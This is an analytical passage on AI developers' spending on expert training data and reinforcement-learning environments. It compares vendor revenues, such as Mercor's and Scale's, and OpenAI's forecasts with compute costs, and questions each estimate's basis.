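Compute is the largest item in every row, but the estimate behind it is unreliable. It is based on what customers would pay for the computing, which may be well above what it costs the developer to run. Mechanize also had a reason to favour a high figure, because it was arguing that developers with large compute bills should buy more expensive tasks.

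The number of attempts is questionable too. Erdil and colleagues attribute their figure of 64 attempts per task to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 per question for R1-Zero, and Surge used 16 for CoreCraft. With 16 attempts, compute falls to $600 per task, and in the middle row task writing would take 53% of the budget and compute 32%. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts compute at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task with 100 to 1,000 attempts. At $10, compute would be less than 1% of the budget.

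Exclusive deals also reduce compute's share of the total. If the $300,000 and $1,000 prices are for products that several developers can buy, exclusive rights at four times those prices would bring the total to $7.6 million. Compute, even at $2,400 per task, would make up 32% of that.

The vendor's bill is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the compute estimate. Task writing accounts for 77% of the bill when tasks cost $1,000 each, and 40% when they cost $200. The task writers receive only part of this, since the price also covers managers, quality checks and the vendor's profit.

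### Where human data ends

Experts can also produce much of an environment's contents, although the budget treats the $300,000 environment as software. For the 12 legal projects in APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had professionals play partners, associates and a client for five to ten days, leaving about 160 files in each simulated office. Lawyers also wrote the tasks and the rubrics for grading them. They expected the tasks to take a professional 2.4 hours on average.

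Engineers supplied the mail, calendar, document and other programs, which the banking and consulting projects also use. Lawyers supplied almost everything specific to this law office. APEX-Agents is a test, but developers can use the same kind of package for training. An employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one.

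Building a copied website with automatic checks takes far less expertise. Kourabi and Patel report that vendors hire programmers overseas to rebuild the pages of sites such as the delivery service DoorDash, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied sites. This paid work is routine programming and requires no special knowledge of medicine or law.

Building these environments may not even require programmers. Chae and colleagues had an AI coding tool rebuild 149 websites from screenshots for about $3.60 each, including tasks and programs to check the answers. In one task, the model must give the name and price of the first apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio, when listings are sorted by price, lowest first. The checker looks up the answer through the site's own code. A small model trained on 97 of the sites improved from 7.9% to 13.9% on a separate test of web tasks. In a sample inspected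 by four graduate students, the checkers judged success correctly only 76% of the time. Chae and colleagues trace most of the errors to faulty database resets, which they say are easy to detect and fix. A similar project, *WebHarbor* (2026), still relies on people to validate its copies of websites.

Successful attempts reused as demonstrations are harder to classify, because the training is imitation but the worked answers come from a model. Chae and colleagues had a model attempt each task, used the checker to discard the failures, and trained their models on the successes. Kourabi and Patel report that records of attempts in website copies are also reused in later training. If a lawyer's rubric was used to select a successful attempt, that attempt reflects some of the lawyer's judgement, though the developer pays for that judgement only once. Sometimes a person also verifies each reused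 attempt, which brings back the cost of human labour.

The same kind of expert work can be counted as either human data or an environment. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes training with experts' rubrics both in CoreCraft and on 1,000 written prompts that need no simulated software. The prompts would probably count as human data and CoreCraft as an environment, though in both cases experts wrote the tasks and criteria, and a model applied the criteria.

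Vendors have little reason to keep the human data and environment businesses apart. Barber and Denain found that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all began mainly with human data and now sell environments too. The Information describes startups that hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering and also build copies of Salesforce and Excel. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* advertises environments for banking and consulting. Working finance professionals wrote and reviewed every problem in Halluminate's test on company acquisitions.

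Mercor has expanded its training environment business through acquisitions. In February 2026 it acquired Sepal AI, which sold both training data and environments, according to Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026). In July it bought Deeptune, whose engineers had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, divides an environment into software, tasks and verifiers, his word for graders. Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers, and Deeptune builds the software. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that the companies didn't disclose the price and that Foody had invested in Deeptune a few months earlier, largely with a purchase in mind.

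In November, Foody announced new funding, partly to build more environments (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). Mercor's revenue therefore includes sales of both expert data and environments. Adding vendors' revenue to a separate estimate of environment spending will probably count some of the money twice.

### How much of the learning comes from people

Even when experts receive most of the money, the model may learn mostly from its own attempts. An expert writes a task once, and the model can attempt it hundreds of times. Under Erdil and colleagues' assumptions, the model makes 320,000 attempts at 1,000 tasks and generates 160 million tokens per task. If the instruction, rubric and reference solution for a task came to 5,000 tokens, the model would produce 32,000 tokens for every one that a person wrote. With heavier reuse, the model could attempt each task thousands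 of times, and the human share of the tokens would shrink further.

Counting tokens understates what the experts do, because the few pages they write determine which of the model's many attempts training reinforces. But the count is a fair guide to who works out the steps. CoreCraft's grader judged only the final reply. After training, GLM 4.6 compared dates more carefully when looking for orders, and on Toolathlon it took about 33 turns per task, up from 28, apparently because it checked more of its work. Nobody had given it demonstrations of these behaviors in CoreCraft, but like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it built on what it had already learned.

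Tasks also need replacing sooner than software. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models, but developers keep needing harder tasks as their models improve. The longer an environment stays in use, the larger the share of the vendor's bill that goes to writing tasks, unless models can write good enough tasks themselves.

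## How much developers spend on expert data

Developers publish almost nothing about what they pay for expert data, so most estimates start from vendors' revenue. That revenue has grown very quickly, but part of it comes from other kinds of customers and other products, and the most widely quoted figures cover a single month.

### What vendors' figures count

Gross revenue is everything a vendor bills, including the money it passes on to contractors. If a developer pays $120 for an hour of a lawyer's time and the lawyer gets $80, the vendor's gross revenue is $120, though it keeps only $40. Gross revenue is the right measure of what developers spend, but it makes the vendor's business look much bigger than it is. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Mercor reportedly includes contractors' pay in its annualised revenue.

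Mercor's contractors get about the same share as the lawyer in this example. The Information saw Mercor's financial documents in July 2026, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of its report, says that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. This margin has to cover employees and computing, and Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

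A run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than what customers paid over the past year. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that Scale's run rate had reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, a year in which Scale took in about $870 million. Both figures can be right, because the run rate implies revenue of $125 million in December, while the annual revenue implies an average of about $73 million a month.

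Some spending doesn't go to vendors. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, June 2026) reported that Meta had drafted engineers in a 6,500-person unit to label data. Vendors sell the same kind of work, but Meta pays these engineers through its own payroll. Totals based on vendor payments could miss a large amount of such spending. In Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale, then one of the two biggest vendors, accounted for a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. The rest could have come from other vendors, licensed material and OpenAI's own staff.

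Vendors also sell to organisations that don't train frontier models. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Defense Department among Scale's customers. Scale also builds AI applications. According to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026), that business was on course in July 2026 to overtake Scale's data business within 18 months. Scale's total revenue is therefore becoming a poorer guide to what developers spend on data.

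Adding up vendors' revenue can count some work twice, because vendors buy from one another. In 2024, for example, Scale ordered 1,200 engineers from Mercor. Their work brought in revenue for Mercor, and presumably for Scale as well when it billed its customers.

### Mercor's first half of 2026

The choice of figure matters a lot for Mercor. The Information reports that it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first six months of 2026, an average of about $102 million a month. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Foody said in July that its run rate had passed $2 billion in June, which works out to about $167 million for that month.

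Rapid growth reconciles the two. If revenue rose by the same percentage every month and ended at $167 million, then each month's revenue was some fraction $q$ of the next month's, and in millions of dollars

$$167\,(1+q+q^2+q^3+q^4+q^5)=614$$

Solving gives $q \approx 0.8$, or growth of about 25% a month. Revenue would have been $55 million in January, $68 million in February, $85 million in March, $107 million in April and $133 million in May. January's figure is a run rate of about $655 million, a plausible increase from the $500 million that Foody announced in September 2025.

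June may also have been an unusually good month. 茄子's summary mentions a doubling since the start of the year, though it is unclear what doubled. If it was the run rate, revenue was about $83 million in January and averaged only $91 million over the next four months. Most of the growth would then have come in June, and multiplying that month's revenue by twelve would be an unreliable way to estimate the year's revenue.

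The $614 million was 70% more than Mercor's revenue in all of 2025, which must have been about $361 million. Mercor told investors it expected a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. If revenue climbs steadily to that level, Mercor will take in about $1.2 billion in the second half of the year and about $1.8 billion over the full year, five times its 2025 total.

About 91% of the half-year's revenue, or $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Some of that money paid for environments.

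### Four vendors since 2023

Few of the available figures for different vendors measure the same thing over the same period. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a profile for the investment firm Contrary that also covers competitors, gives the fullest account of the early years. Scale's target for 2026 comes from *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026).

| Vendor | When | Amount | What it measures | Source |
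|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 2023 | $1 million | Run rate, as a staffing agency | *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor | February 2025 | $75 million | Run rate | Kim |
| Mercor | September 2025 | $500 million | Gross run rate | *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor | All of 2025 | About $361 million | Gross revenue, calculated from the 70% rise | The Information |
| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614 million | Gross revenue for six months | The Information |
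| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | Gross run rate | Riley |
| Mercor | End of 2026 | $2.8 billion | Mercor's forecast of its run rate | 茄子 |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion | Revenue for the year | Kim |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Revenue for the year | Kim |
| Scale AI | End of 2024 | $1.5 billion | Estimated run rate | Sacra |
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion | Revenue Scale reportedly expected | *Feeding the machine* |
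| Scale AI | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Revenue target, all businesses | Faisal |
| Handshake | About mid-2025 | $5–10 million | Gross run rate, AI training only | The Information |
| Handshake | November 2025 | $150 million | Run rate, AI training only | *Feeding the machine* |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | Gross run rate, AI training only | The Information |
| Handshake | About mid-2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Gross run rate, AI training only | The Information |

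Mercor's first million dollars is a poor starting point for a history of the human data industry. The company was then placing software engineers with startups, and Scale and Surge were already the established suppliers of human data. Mercor has therefore grown faster since 2023 than the industry as a whole.

Handshake's reported revenue jumped from $150 million in November 2025 to $550 million two months later. The growth may be real, since its chief executive complained in the autumn that the company couldn't meet demand. But the figures came from different outlets, and the November one may count revenue differently.

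Little information about Surge's finances is public. Vendors' revenue often becomes public when they raise money, which Surge had never done before 2025. Edwin Chen started the company in 2020 with "a couple million" dollars of savings, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. He still owned about three-quarters of it in 2025. That year, Reuters reported that Surge was seeking $1 billion at a valuation of $15 billion.

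Several smaller vendors also have substantial sales. Kim gives a run rate of about $300 million for Turing and 2024 revenue of $134 million for Invisible Technologies. Micro1, which began as a recruiter of software engineers, increased its run rate from $7 million at the start of 2025 to $100 million by December.

### Customers who can leave

Some of this growth was business that Scale lost. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% non-voting stake in Scale. The price valued the whole company at about $29 billion, roughly double its previous valuation. Meta also got Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other key employees, so the price is weak evidence of the value of the data alone. The figures above don't include the $14.3 billion as spending on data, because it was an investment.

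Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, equal to nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue, according to Sacra. It pulled back after Meta invested in Scale. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale, but its spokesperson told Fortune that it had begun doing so before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Scale cut 14% of its staff in July, according to CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment*.

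Kim writes that OpenAI and Google severed their relationships with Scale, but the break doesn't seem to have been complete. In September 2025 Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that the company was still working with both, as well as with Microsoft and xAI. According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale also said that its data business had grown every month since Meta invested. How much of the lost work came back is unknown.

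Mercor's run rate rose from $75 million in February 2025 to more than $450 million in September, but some of that revenue came from work that Scale would otherwise have done. Adding up the gains of the fastest-growing vendors without subtracting other vendors' losses would therefore overstate the increase in developers' spending.

Mercor faces the same risk. It has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. A security breach in March 2026 led Meta to pause its work with Mercor, and Meta hadn't resumed by July. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, treats Meta's business as lost. Mercor's revenue still climbed steeply, so other customers more than made up for the loss.

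The Australian vendor Appen got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025, after customers left and training methods changed.

Mercor hopes to depend less on developers of foundation models. It forecasts that AI startups and large companies in other industries will bring in more of its revenue than these developers by 2028, and that the developers will supply less than a third by 2030. Its investor materials list the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. Forecasts in investor pitches tend to be optimistic, and in early 2026 AI startups and large companies in other industries supplied at most 9% of Mercor's revenue.

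In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025. Part of the money bought shares from employees, and Mercor hasn't said how much went to the company. The new valuation is about ten times Mercor's gross run rate in June, or about 30 times what remains after paying contractors. In October 2025 the valuation was about 22 times the gross run rate. Investors may have accepted a lower multiple in 2026 because they expected growth to slow, or because they gave more weight to Mercor's reliance on a few customers.

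### Two estimates of the whole market

*Feeding the machine* reports that developers spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies. The figure is based on rough estimates by investors and industry insiders. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), an essay calling for far more investment in data, the AI researcher Will DePue puts the total at roughly $7 billion a year. His estimate is lower than the earlier one, although Mercor's revenue had grown several times over between the two.

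DePue counts only what developers pay vendors, while the spending described by The Verge's sources could also include developers' own staff. The totals may also cover different kinds of data, since either could include licences for existing material or copies of business software. An estimate based on what vendors keep would be far below one based on what they bill. Neither source explains its method, and investors who own shares in vendors gain when the market looks large.

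The vendors' own figures suggest that the higher estimate, $10 billion, covers more than vendors' sales. For 2025, Mercor's $361 million, Turing's $300 million run rate and the full $2 billion that Scale hoped for come to about $4 billion when combined with the 2024 revenue of Surge and Invisible. Unless Surge's sales grew sixfold in a year, the other $6 billion must have come from smaller vendors, other kinds of data or work inside developers.

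The same sum for mid-2026 comes closer to DePue's $7 billion. Mercor's $2 billion, Handshake's nearly $1 billion and Scale's $1 billion add up to about $4 billion. The older figures for Surge, Turing, Invisible and Micro1 bring the total to about $5.7 billion. The remaining $1.3 billion would have to cover any growth at those four companies and all the revenue of dozens of others, so $7 billion may be low. But this sum is crude because it mixes run rates with annual revenue, includes Scale's revenue from business and government customers, and probably counts some work twice.

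If other vendors pay contractors about two-thirds of what they bill, as Mercor does, contractors would receive about $4.7 billion from $7 billion of sales.

### More hours or higher prices

Developers could be spending more because they buy more hours of expert work or because each hour costs more. Mercor is the only vendor that has enough published figures to try to separate the two effects.

In October 2025 Mercor paid contractors an average of $85 an hour and more than $1.5 million a day, according to Kim, or about 17,600 hours of work a day. The daily figure probably refers to working days, since $1.5 million every day of the year would add up to about $550 million, more than Mercor's run rate at the time. Lora Kelley's 2026 report put the payments at more than $4 million a day. At $85 an hour, that would buy about 47,000 hours, 2.7 times as many as in October.

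Average pay may have risen in the meantime. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* reports an average of $95 an hour, which would make the new total about 42,000 hours, still 2.4 times the old one. But the $95 figure seems to date from around the same time as the $85 one, so the difference is weak evidence that pay rose.

Developers probably paid somewhat more per hour, because Mercor kept a larger share. At a gross margin of 27%, an hour that earns the contractor $85 costs the developer about $116. (Kim reports a mark-up of roughly 35% in early 2024, which gives nearly the same price.) At a margin of 33%, the developer pays about $127, or 9% more.

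That increase is small compared with the growth in sales. Mercor's revenue run rate quadrupled between September 2025 and June 2026. Even if the hourly price had risen by half, the number of hours would have had to grow to about 2.7 times the earlier level. This overstates the hours because it treats all of Mercor's revenue as hourly work, but most of the growth still seems to come from more people doing more work.

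Average pay can also rise because vendors hire better-paid kinds of workers. AI Productivity contrasts data labellers who took a 24% pay cut with poets earning $150 an hour. A vendor that replaced those labellers with poets would pay more per hour on average without raising anyone's rate. Developers' demand has moved towards professionals, so part of any increase in price probably reflects a different mix of workers.

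### Signs of slowing in late 2026

Palazzolo, a technology reporter, writes that developers have cut their spending with vendors from time to time, and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets in one earlier year. Vendors responded by looking for other buyers. Appen, for example, increasingly sells to Chinese developers. Scale refuses to, and *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) reports that the company has turned down revenue as a result.

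The clearest trouble in late 2026 is also at Scale. In early December it laid off dozens of people from the team that supplies frontier developers, including OpenAI and Google. It said it was still investing in that business and reorganising to meet customers' changing needs. Its full-time staff had already shrunk to about 1,300 by mid-year. Its 2026 revenue target of just over $1 billion is about half what it had reportedly expected for 2025, even though its applications business has been growing.

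Scale's difficulties are weak evidence about developers' total spending, because its rivals took much of the work it lost. Faisal offers a broader explanation, that the biggest developers are doing more of their data work in-house, but gives no source. Meta did draft engineers for such work, but it had also paused its contract with Mercor after the breach, so it may have relied on employees for reasons specific to Meta.

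Investors were still funding vendors in the autumn. In addition to Mercor's round, the training data vendor Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). These deals reflect what investors expect vendors to earn from business customers as well as developers, so developers' orders could weaken before investors noticed.

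Mercor's forecast implies that its growth will slow markedly. Its run rate would rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion in December, or about 6% a month, compared with roughly 25% a month in the first half if growth was steady. But 6% a month would still nearly double revenue in a year.

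## Spending on experts, environments and compute compared

No public account separates what developers pay experts from what they pay for environments. OpenAI forecasts the two as a single sum, and vendors such as Mercor sell both, often together. How the combined amount compares with spending on compute depends on which compute is included. Spending on data appears larger than the cost of the final training runs of a few released models, but small compared with everything developers spend on compute for research and training.

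### What Anthropic discussed and what vendors sold

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments*, which relays TechCrunch's account, also says the leaders "discussed" the spending. ForkLog, another news site, mentions rumours of up to $1 billion to build and operate virtual applications. This figure is a maximum rather than a minimum, and it could include the cost of running environments as well as buying them.

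Estimates of actual purchases are much lower. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, describes Anthropic as apparently the largest buyer of environments for coding and computer use, spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors in those fields. Wing expected this spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, it would grow to between $60 million and $450 million, less than half of what Anthropic had discussed.

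Wing led the latest funding round at Bespoke Labs, an environment company that has raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). That stake gives Wing a reason to overstate the market, which makes its low figure more believable. But the figure leaves out vendors in other fields and anything Anthropic builds for itself. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told TechCrunch that the major developers do build environments in-house and turn to vendors because the work is complex.

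It would also be hard to spend a billion dollars through startups' usual contracts. The Information reports that the smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Spending $1 billion would take 500 contracts at $2 million each. Anthropic could have a large number of contracts, because it has tried many startups and its individual teams or researchers often strike their own deals. OpenAI buys through a central data team.

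How much Anthropic went on to spend isn't public, but vendors' sales give a rough lower limit for the whole market. The Information reported that Fleet, a two-year-old startup that builds environments, had more than $60 million in annualised revenue when it was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million. Its annualised revenue had been $1 million late in the previous year. Fleet calculates annualised revenue from a quarter's revenue, not a single month's.

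Halluminate, which specializes in finance, raised $30 million in October 2026. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that four of the top five closed-source American developers are paying customers and that the company's run rate has passed the mid-eight figures. If that means about $50 million, Halluminate sells more than $5 million a year for each of its nine employees, and Halluminate and Fleet together sell about $110 million a year.

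Larger vendors may sell more environments than either startup. Scale wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data projects involve environments, though this is a share of projects, not dollars. Developers therefore probably spent at least $100 million on environments in 2026, and could easily have spent several times that. No public evidence shows that any one developer spent $1 billion.

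Investors are betting that developers will buy more environments. Deeptune raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed four months later to sell itself to Mercor. TechCrunch names Prime Intellect and Mechanize among the startups that grew out of this demand. Some backers are well placed to judge the demand, because people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in both Halluminate and Bespoke Labs.

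Environments may also become more expensive. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that their complexity has to double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. If costs rose at the same rate, an environment that could challenge the best models would cost about three to four times as much after a year. Wu sells environments, and AI coding tools are making the software cheaper to build, so the increase could be much smaller.

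### OpenAI's two forecasts

Two internal forecasts from OpenAI seem to point in opposite directions:

| | Falling forecast | Rising forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | "Data" | Experts and environments |
| Starting amount | $500 million | About $1 billion in 2025 |
| Later amount | $200 million a year towards the end of the decade | $8 billion in 2030 |

The falling forecast appears in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, which says data will cost $500 million "this year". PC Gamer describes its source, a report by The Information, as new, but The Information published these projections on 9 October 2024 in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024). Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* quotes that article, and the main figures match PC Gamer's: a $14 billion loss in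 2026, $44 billion of losses from 2023 to 2028, and $200 billion of spending through the end of the decade.

The $500 million is a figure for 2024. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*, from the same month as Weinberg's article, lists it among that year's costs. PC Gamer's estimate of $4 billion in revenue for 2025 also fits 2024 better. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites audited accounts seen by Zitron that show revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025.

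It is harder to establish what OpenAI counted as data. PC Gamer refers to acquiring training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* interprets the decline as a sign of less reliance on outside sources, then mentions OpenAI's licensing deals with media companies. Payments to contractors could be part of the $500 million or be counted elsewhere. TheWrap reports projected revenue of $4 billion and a loss of $5 billion, which implies costs of about $9 billion. The items it lists, including data, add up to $6.9 billion, and the remaining $2.1 billion or so could easily include payments to contractors.

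The rising forecast dates from September 2025. If the earlier forecast covered every kind of data, OpenAI raised its expected spending for the end of the decade 40-fold in eleven months. If it covered mainly licences, OpenAI may simply have expected to pay publishers less and experts more. The published descriptions fit both readings, so the change may not be a reversal. Either way, the $1 billion OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in 2025 was twice everything it had counted as data spending for 2024.

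Higher pay may explain part of the increase. ForkLog reports that Labelbox, a vendor that supplies specialists to OpenAI, expected top experts' rates to reach $150 to $250 an hour within eighteen months. At the time, nearly 10% of Labelbox's contractors earned more than $120 an hour.

OpenAI's compute forecasts also rose. In October 2024 it expected to spend $10 billion on training in 2026, plus $5 billion on research. By early 2026 it expected to spend $32 billion on training that year and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

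A rise from $1 billion to $8 billion over five years is growth of about 52% a year. At a steady pace, spending on experts and environments from 2025 through 2030 would total

$$1+1.52+2.30+3.48+5.28+8 \approx \$22 \text{ billion}$$

In the same month as that forecast, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected computing costs of more than $150 billion over the same six years, so experts and environments would cost at most about 14% as much as compute. In February 2026 OpenAI was aiming for roughly $600 billion of compute through 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026). If its forecast for experts and environments hadn't changed, they would cost about 4% as much as compute. OpenAI may well have raised that forecast too, but no newer figure is public.

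### The estimate that puts data ahead

Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion about 2024. They estimated that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the compute for training the leading models. Their method was to add up revenue estimates for vendors such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, then divide by the reported compute costs of top models released that year:

$$\frac{\text{vendors' revenue in 2024}}{\text{compute for the final training runs of models released in 2024}} \approx 3.1$$

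The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. Scale and Surge alone had combined revenue of about $2.07 billion in 2024. If Zhu and Kang used similar revenue figures, the final training runs for all the models together cost only around $700 million.

A final training run produces the version of a model that a developer releases. Before it, researchers run many experiments and abandon some models. Zhu and Kang state in footnotes that they exclude the cost of this earlier research and of building data centres. That is a reasonable way to define the marginal cost of compute, which is the extra cost of one more training run.

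Comparisons that count only the compute for final training runs don't restrict data in the same way. Vendors' revenue includes all the data customers bought that year, whether they used it in a final run, an experiment or a test set, or never used it. Developers can also use the same data to train several models. A fair comparison would compare either all the data with all the research compute, or only the data used in final runs with the compute for those runs.

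The two totals also cover different organisations. Google's payments to Scale count as data costs, but none of the models that Zhu and Kang name comes from Google. Including those payments raises the ratio, as does including payments from Scale's business and government customers. Leaving out developers' in-house data work lowers it.

A count of models released in 2024 also leaves out GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but released in 2025. Vendors' 2024 revenue may still include what OpenAI paid for data to train it.

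Zhu and Kang also report that data labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew only 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that Mercor drives most of this figure and don't expect such growth to continue. The 88-fold figure reflects Mercor's very small starting point and can't be the growth of vendors' combined sales. Dividing just the $2.07 billion from Scale and Surge by 88 gives about $24 million for 2023, when both were already established suppliers.

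Zhu and Kang's two examples of individual models rely on an assumed price of $100 per human-labelled sample. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on compute to train MiniMax-M1 by reinforcement learning with around 140,000 samples. At the assumed price, those samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. The SkyRL-SQL project spent $360 on compute to train a model to write database queries. Its 600 training examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.

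Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than training in both cases even if the price they assume were ten times too high. But that price, $100, is what a human-made sample might cost, and they don't show that either project paid it. MiniMax's report doesn't give its labelling costs, and developers can produce samples with another model instead. The two cases suggest that data could cost more than a small, efficient training run if people had to write every sample, but they are much weaker evidence of what developers spend.

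### Counting the rest of the compute

OpenAI's figures for 2024 allow both comparisons within one company. Epoch AI gives ranges for GPT-4.5's final run: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 70,000 chips running for 125 days (3,000 hours) at $2, the run would cost

$$70{,}000 \times 3{,}000 \times \$2 = \$420 \text{ million}$$

The lowest values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion. OpenAI's $500 million for data is therefore within the range of estimates for this one run, and probably a little more than the run cost.

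OpenAI spent far more on compute for research and development as a whole. Epoch AI puts the 2024 total at about $5 billion, with $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. The research figure is uncertain because OpenAI spread that cost over several years in its accounts, and Epoch AI had to assume how many. It assumed two years. If only the $1 billion that OpenAI recorded for 2024 is counted, the total is still $4 billion.

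| Spending on data | Compute | Data spending per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of leading models released in 2024 | $3.10 |
| OpenAI's data costs, 2024: $500 million | Final run of GPT-4.5: about $420 million | $1.19 |
| Revenue of Scale and Surge, 2024: $2.07 billion | OpenAI's research and training, 2024: $5 billion | $0.41 |
| OpenAI's data costs, 2024: $500 million | OpenAI's research and training, 2024: $5 billion | $0.10 |
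| OpenAI's plan for experts and environments, 2025: $1 billion | OpenAI's research and development payments to Microsoft, 2025: $10.59 billion | $0.09 |

The third row mixes different buyers, but the gap is hard to dispute, because OpenAI alone spent more than twice as much on research and training compute as Scale and Surge received from all their customers. The last row compares a planned figure with an actual one, and it could understate compute because OpenAI may have bought some from other suppliers. Zitron thinks the payment to Microsoft was most likely for training. OpenAI's total research and development expense that year was $19.18 billion, and the audited figures that Zitron published don't list data separately.

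Companies' total expenses limit what they could have spent on data. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI broke down the spending of three developers. The last column below covers everything except compute, including salaries, rent and marketing, so data can account for only part of it.

| Developer and period | Research and development compute | All spending except compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
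| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $134 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $120 million |

None of the three companies could have spent more on data than on research compute, even if data had been its only other expense. The Anthropic row is the least certain because it comes from press reports of projections made near the end of the year, while MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they listed their shares. MiniMax's research compute over those nine months cost about 280 times as much as the M1 training run and ten times the hypothetical $14 million for data.

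Anthropic's compute bill has since grown sharply. When it filed to sell shares in October 2026, it reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Compute is the company's largest operating expense and reached $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

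If Anthropic did spend the full $1 billion on environments, evenly over a year, the $500 million spent in six months would equal about 6% of its compute and infrastructure expense for those months. That expense also covers serving customers, which is unrelated to training. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If that share stayed the same, the environments would have cost about 9% as much as research compute.

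The filing doesn't rule out larger purchases of data. Anthropic had $16.286 billion of revenue and a $693 million operating loss in the half-year, which implies about $8 billion of operating costs besides compute and infrastructure. Neither EconoTimes nor Forlini reports how much of that Anthropic spent on data. But Mercor's sales to all makers of foundation models in the same six months were $560 million, about 6% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense.

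Even DePue's estimate of roughly $7 billion a year for the whole data market is less than a quarter of the $32 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on training in 2026. Spending on data would look large again compared with the cost of a single final training run. That comparison suits a company that already knows how to train a model and wants to repeat the process, but developers trying to make better models also have to pay for experiments.

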